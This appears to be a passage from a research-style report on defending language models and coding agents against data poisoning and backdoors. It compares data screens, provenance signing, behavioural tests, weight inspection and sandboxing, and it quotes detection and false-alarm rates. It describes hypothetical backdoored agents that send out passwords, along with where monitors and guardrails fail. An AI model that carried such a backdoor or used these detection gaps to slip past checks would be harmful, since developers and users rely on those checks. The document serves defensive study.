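- what the attacker knows about the victim's model and settings, and whether they can test the attack before committing to it
- who puts the trigger into the model's input, and in what share of test runs the model actually encounters it
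- the number of poisoned examples, the size of the final training set in both examples and tokens, and the number of passes through it
- where the test tasks came from, how they relate to the training data, and how many separate tasks or projects there were as well as how many runs
- what outcome counts as success, who or what judges it, and how often that judge is wrong for each model and attack
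- the clean model's rate on the same inputs, with the same judge and the same number of attempts
- the values of n and k, the temperature, and the number of harmful answers for each problem, so that others can calculate the rate for a different k
- the average over all the attack settings tried, as well as the best result
- the number of separate training runs and the spread between them, which for the 1.7B model in the pretraining study ran from 1.5% to 25.7% of single answers

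## What can a defender check under each threat model?

A defender can check only what they can see, which depends on how the attacker reaches the model. When Brindle fine-tunes on a public dataset, it has the stranger's 50 examples, so it can scan them, look up who contributed them, and train one model with them and another without. When Brindle downloads a checkpoint, it sees the weights and the model's behaviour but not the supplier's training data. When it uses a model that another company hosts, it sees only the model's answers.

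Published classifications also group defences by what the defender needs access to. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi-language models, separates defences that filter the model's inputs, those that need a trusted clean dataset, and those that need the training data. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences applied after training use the model's internals and a small clean dataset. The user of a hosted model cannot access those internals.

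| Defence | What the defender needs | Attackers it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Data screening | The training data | Data contributor, and indirect attacker if the defender collects the data |
| Provenance records | Records of who supplied each example or checkpoint | Data contributor, and anyone who alters a published checkpoint |
| Behavioural tests | The model's outputs, sometimes also those of the original model | Any, if the tests bring out the behaviour |
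| Inspection of weights | The weights, and usually clean data or an original to compare | Mainly model supplier |
| Clean fine-tuning | The weights, clean data and computing power | Mainly model supplier |
| Limits on the agent | Control of the computer it runs on | Any, but only for harm the agent does itself |

### Screening the training data

Researchers usually score a screen on precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the screen flags. The F1 score combines them:

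F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (August 2025) tested three screens against a triggerless attack, in which a data contributor replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The tests used three small code models fine-tuned on about 1,200 examples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned. Two of the screens, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for examples that produce unusual patterns inside the trained model. The third, static analysis, searches the code for known insecure patterns without running it.

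Spectral signatures and activation clustering did badly even with 20% of the data poisoned. Their best F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.40, respectively. One version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples in a clean dataset.

Static analysis did better, with an F1 of 0.70 at the 20% poisoning rate, but much of that score was due to the large number of poisoned examples. It found 149 of the 240 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. With only 60 poisoned examples, it found 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Recall was about 60% in both cases, but precision fell from 80% to 30%. On data with no poison, it raised 91 false alarms.

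If the stranger's 50 examples contained insecure code of this kind, then at the rates from the 60-example test, a scan of Brindle's 5,000 examples would find about 29 of them, miss about 21 and wrongly flag about 350 others. Engineers could read everything the scan flagged, but the 21 it missed would still go into training. The scan would find none of the comments praising tea, because they are not a security flaw.

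*Train in Vain* (2026) shows the same limitation when dataset owners poison their own code to deter others from training on it without permission. The poisoned code still works. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, raised alerts on 4.3% of the clean code and 4.3% of the poisoned code. A classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, did no better, because any setting that caught more poisoned code also flagged too much clean code.

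Very small amounts of poison are even harder to detect. Earlier studies reported precision above 90% for spectral signatures when 1% of the data was poisoned. But Wang and colleagues found that the method detected none of the poisoned examples in two datasets that had produced working backdoors in code summarisers, one with 8 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000.

However, their version of the method flags only 1.5 times as many examples as the defender expects to be poisoned, which is 12 in the first dataset and 30 in the second. The test therefore shows that no poisoned example ranked near the top of the list of suspects. A defender willing to read a few hundred examples might have found some poisoned ones. A real defender would also have to guess the poisoning rate, which the researchers knew.

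Boisvert and colleagues tested recorded agent sessions with four guardrail models, which are language models built to spot harmful content. The table gives the share of contributed data that each one flagged.

| Guardrail model | WebArena, poisoned | WebArena, clean | τ-Bench, poisoned | τ-Bench, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
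| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

None of these tools would have protected the developer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer service sessions are full of addresses and card details. Boisvert and colleagues argue that such tools fail because they judge each step in isolation. Sending data to a web address can be a normal part of an agent's job, and only the user's request shows whether it was appropriate.

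A developer can also choose training settings to weaken any remaining poison. Wang and colleagues recommend larger batches, and Sun and colleagues suggest training on the requests as well as the responses, but neither is guaranteed to work.

### Tracing where data and weights came from

Provenance records can make a weak screen more useful by letting the developer count flags per contributor. Suppose one contributor supplied 454 poisoned examples to the WebArena dataset, a rate of 1%. At the rates in the table, AprielGuard would flag about 14 of them, compared with about 3 from an honest contributor who supplied the same number. The screen is nearly useless for judging individual examples, but this difference could identify the contributor, and the developer could then remove everything that person had supplied. This is only a calculation, and the method would not work on τ-Bench, where AprielGuard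 flagged clean sessions more often than poisoned ones.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes that developers sign and record weights and training data, as many already do for ordinary software. A platform could then verify which checkpoint it was running. If Brindle wanted Alibaba's original Qwen model, it could check the signature and find that someone had altered the copy it downloaded.

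A signature shows who released a file, not whether the model is safe. A dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored checkpoint, and *Kerkoporta* notes that there is no established way to certify that a checkpoint has no backdoor. An honest supplier may also have trained on poisoned web text without knowing it. For this reason, Hu and colleagues argue that an agent's security depends partly on where its pretraining data came from. Brindle could check the data's origin only if the developer had kept and published the records.

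### Testing how the model behaves

Ordinary capability tests are a poor way to find poisoning, so a defender has to test for the harmful behaviour itself. Across the 12 models in *PoisonForge*, the poisoned and original versions' scores on three standard benchmarks differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and never by more than 3.4.

One such test needs only the model's outputs, so even the user of a hosted model could run it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* introduces CodeScan, which checks code-completion models for specific types of security flaw. The defender must name the types but doesn't need to know the trigger. For each type, the defender supplies about 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code. CodeScan adds one possible next word at a time, has the model continue, and looks for a code structure that recurs across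 the prompts. Another language model then checks whether that structure contains the flaw.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters and identified the planted flaw in 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%). With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Even at 7.4%, routine screening of a public hub where one checkpoint in 1,000 was poisoned would produce about 74 false alarms for every poisoned model found.

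The main tests of CodeScan looked for the same three types of flaw that the researchers had planted. A defender who left the planted type out of the search could miss the attack. The tests did not cover agents that issue harmful commands. In one model with three versions of a single flaw, CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model rarely produced.

A defender who also has the original model can search more widely. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare a fine-tuned model with the one it started from, without access to either model's weights or to the training data. Both models read the same text, and the method measures how much their predictions of the next word differ:

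D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next word, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero if the two sets are identical. The method calculates an average D for each of 141 kinds of task and picks the three with the highest averages. Because benign fine-tuning also changes predictions, the method then samples both models' answers to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that is common in the fine-tuned model's answers and absent from the original's.

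This method would suit Brindle well, since no clean model praises tea. Sun and colleagues tested it on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones, but they used ordinary text tasks, not code. The method raises an alarm only if the phrase appears in at least 60% of answers, so a model that praised tea in 30% of its answers would pass. So would one with the 38.8% average success rate that *PoisonForge* measured for poems.

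Brindle could get a closer comparison by training a second model on everything except the stranger's examples. Any difference between the two models would be due to those examples or to chance variation between training runs. Both runs should include the rest of the data, because Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German answers showed that a poisoned set can look harmless when a model trains on it alone.

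Other tests run while the model is in use. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests code search models, which find existing code that matches a query. A poisoned model ranks insecure code higher when the query contains a certain common word. MT4DP replaces common words in the query with rarer synonyms or a blank and checks how much the ranking changes. A large change suggests the model was responding to the word itself rather than the query's meaning.

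The team tested MT4DP on 1,000 queries, 100 of them poisoned. On a search model built on CodeBERT, its average precision was 19.45% and its average F1 was 27.32%, which means it caught roughly 46 of the poisoned queries and wrongly flagged about 190 clean ones. Its F1 was well above the 9.39% of the best earlier method, but flagging every query would have scored 18%. Its average accuracy was 75.18%, while flagging none would have given 90%. A preliminary experiment suggests why there were so many false alarms. Swapping in synonyms moved results by an average of 100.8 places in a poisoned model and 86.9 places in a clean one.

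A defender can have a second model check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Boisvert and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5 as this checker. GPT-5 mini caught every harmful action on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught no harmful actions and flagged 89% of harmless ones. The full-size GPT-5 caught only 29% of harmful actions on WebArena and 23% on τ-Bench. A developer who had tested GPT-5 mini only on web tasks would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

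### Inspecting and retraining the weights

Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can examine its weights, but this has not yet helped defenders much. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* contrasts weights with an agent's stored memory, which a defender can check entry by entry and restore to an earlier clean state. Sun and colleagues could locate the poisoned task no better with access to the models' internal activity than with their method based on outputs alone.

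Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights against an attacker who supplies the model. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the base model's weights, then measures how strongly each new task activates them. It flags tasks whose activations fall outside the range seen on clean data. The defender therefore needs the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and some clean data.

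The method flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones, so the developer could learn almost nothing from an alarm. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to clean data that differed from the agent's real work. On τ-Bench, for example, the clean data was mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. Better-matched data might reduce the false alarms, though a developer with a new kind of task may not have any.

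Clean fine-tuning does not require detecting a backdoor first, but its effect on backdoors has ranged from removing most of the behaviour to leaving it almost intact. The developer has no simple way to tell which has happened, so *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* calls for removal methods that come with verifiable evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Why success against one attacker says little about another

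Boisvert and colleagues used AprielGuard to screen WebArena data from two attackers who wanted the same harmful action. It flagged 3.2% of the poisoned examples from the attacker who contributed data, but 69.3% of those from the attacker who deceived a teacher model, with no false alarms in the second case. Testing it only against the second attacker would have made it look like a strong defence against poisoned sessions in general.

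Even the better result would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which might still have been enough to affect the model. The contributor's attack began to have some effect at 225 examples, but that was a different attack, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

Some defences work against one attacker but fail against another because the second attacker has tampered with the model used for comparison. If the stranger's examples taught Brindle's model to praise tea, comparing it with the downloaded checkpoint could reveal the change. If the supplier had already built the habit into the checkpoint, both models would praise tea and the comparison would not reveal it. Brindle would need an earlier, clean version of the model, which may not be public.

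A screening method tested only on heavily poisoned data may also miss the few poisoned examples that a contributor adds. It can't help someone who gets a model from a malicious supplier, because they have no training data to screen.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A defender can limit an agent's permissions without finding the attack. *Kerkoporta* points out that an agent's privileges limit the damage an attack can do, and that agent programs often run with the same privileges as the user. It recommends running the agent in an isolated environment (sandboxing) and giving it access only to the tools it needs.

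Suppose Brindle runs its agent on a separate machine that holds a copy of one project but no passwords or customer records, and that can connect only to a few approved addresses. A command to send out passwords would then fail, whether the model learned it from the stranger's examples, a dishonest supplier or poisoned web text. It would also fail if it came from a prompt injection and the model's training was clean. Brindle would not need to know which had happened. The agent must not be able to override these limits, and they should not rely on someone approving each command, since users of Claude Code approve the great majority of such requests.

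The agent can still misuse whatever access it has. Boisvert and colleagues note that an agent without open network access might delete data, change permissions or send private information through an approved email tool. Tighter limits reduce this risk but also make the agent less useful, because an agent that can't install packages or run the project's tests can do only part of a programmer's job.

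Permission limits also don't protect against insecure code that leaves the sandbox. If a poisoned model writes a flawed login page and a Brindle engineer publishes it, the flaw takes effect on the company's website, where the agent's restrictions don't apply. The code itself needs checking, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Newer language models are much better than older ones at finding flaws in disguised code. The CodeScan study tested several models on 300 pieces of insecure code that GPT-4 had rewritten to escape detection. When simply asked to list any flaws, GPT-4 found 12% to 36% of them, depending on how the code was disguised, while GPT-5 mini found about 95%. All 300 pieces were insecure, so the test does not measure how often the models raise false alarms.
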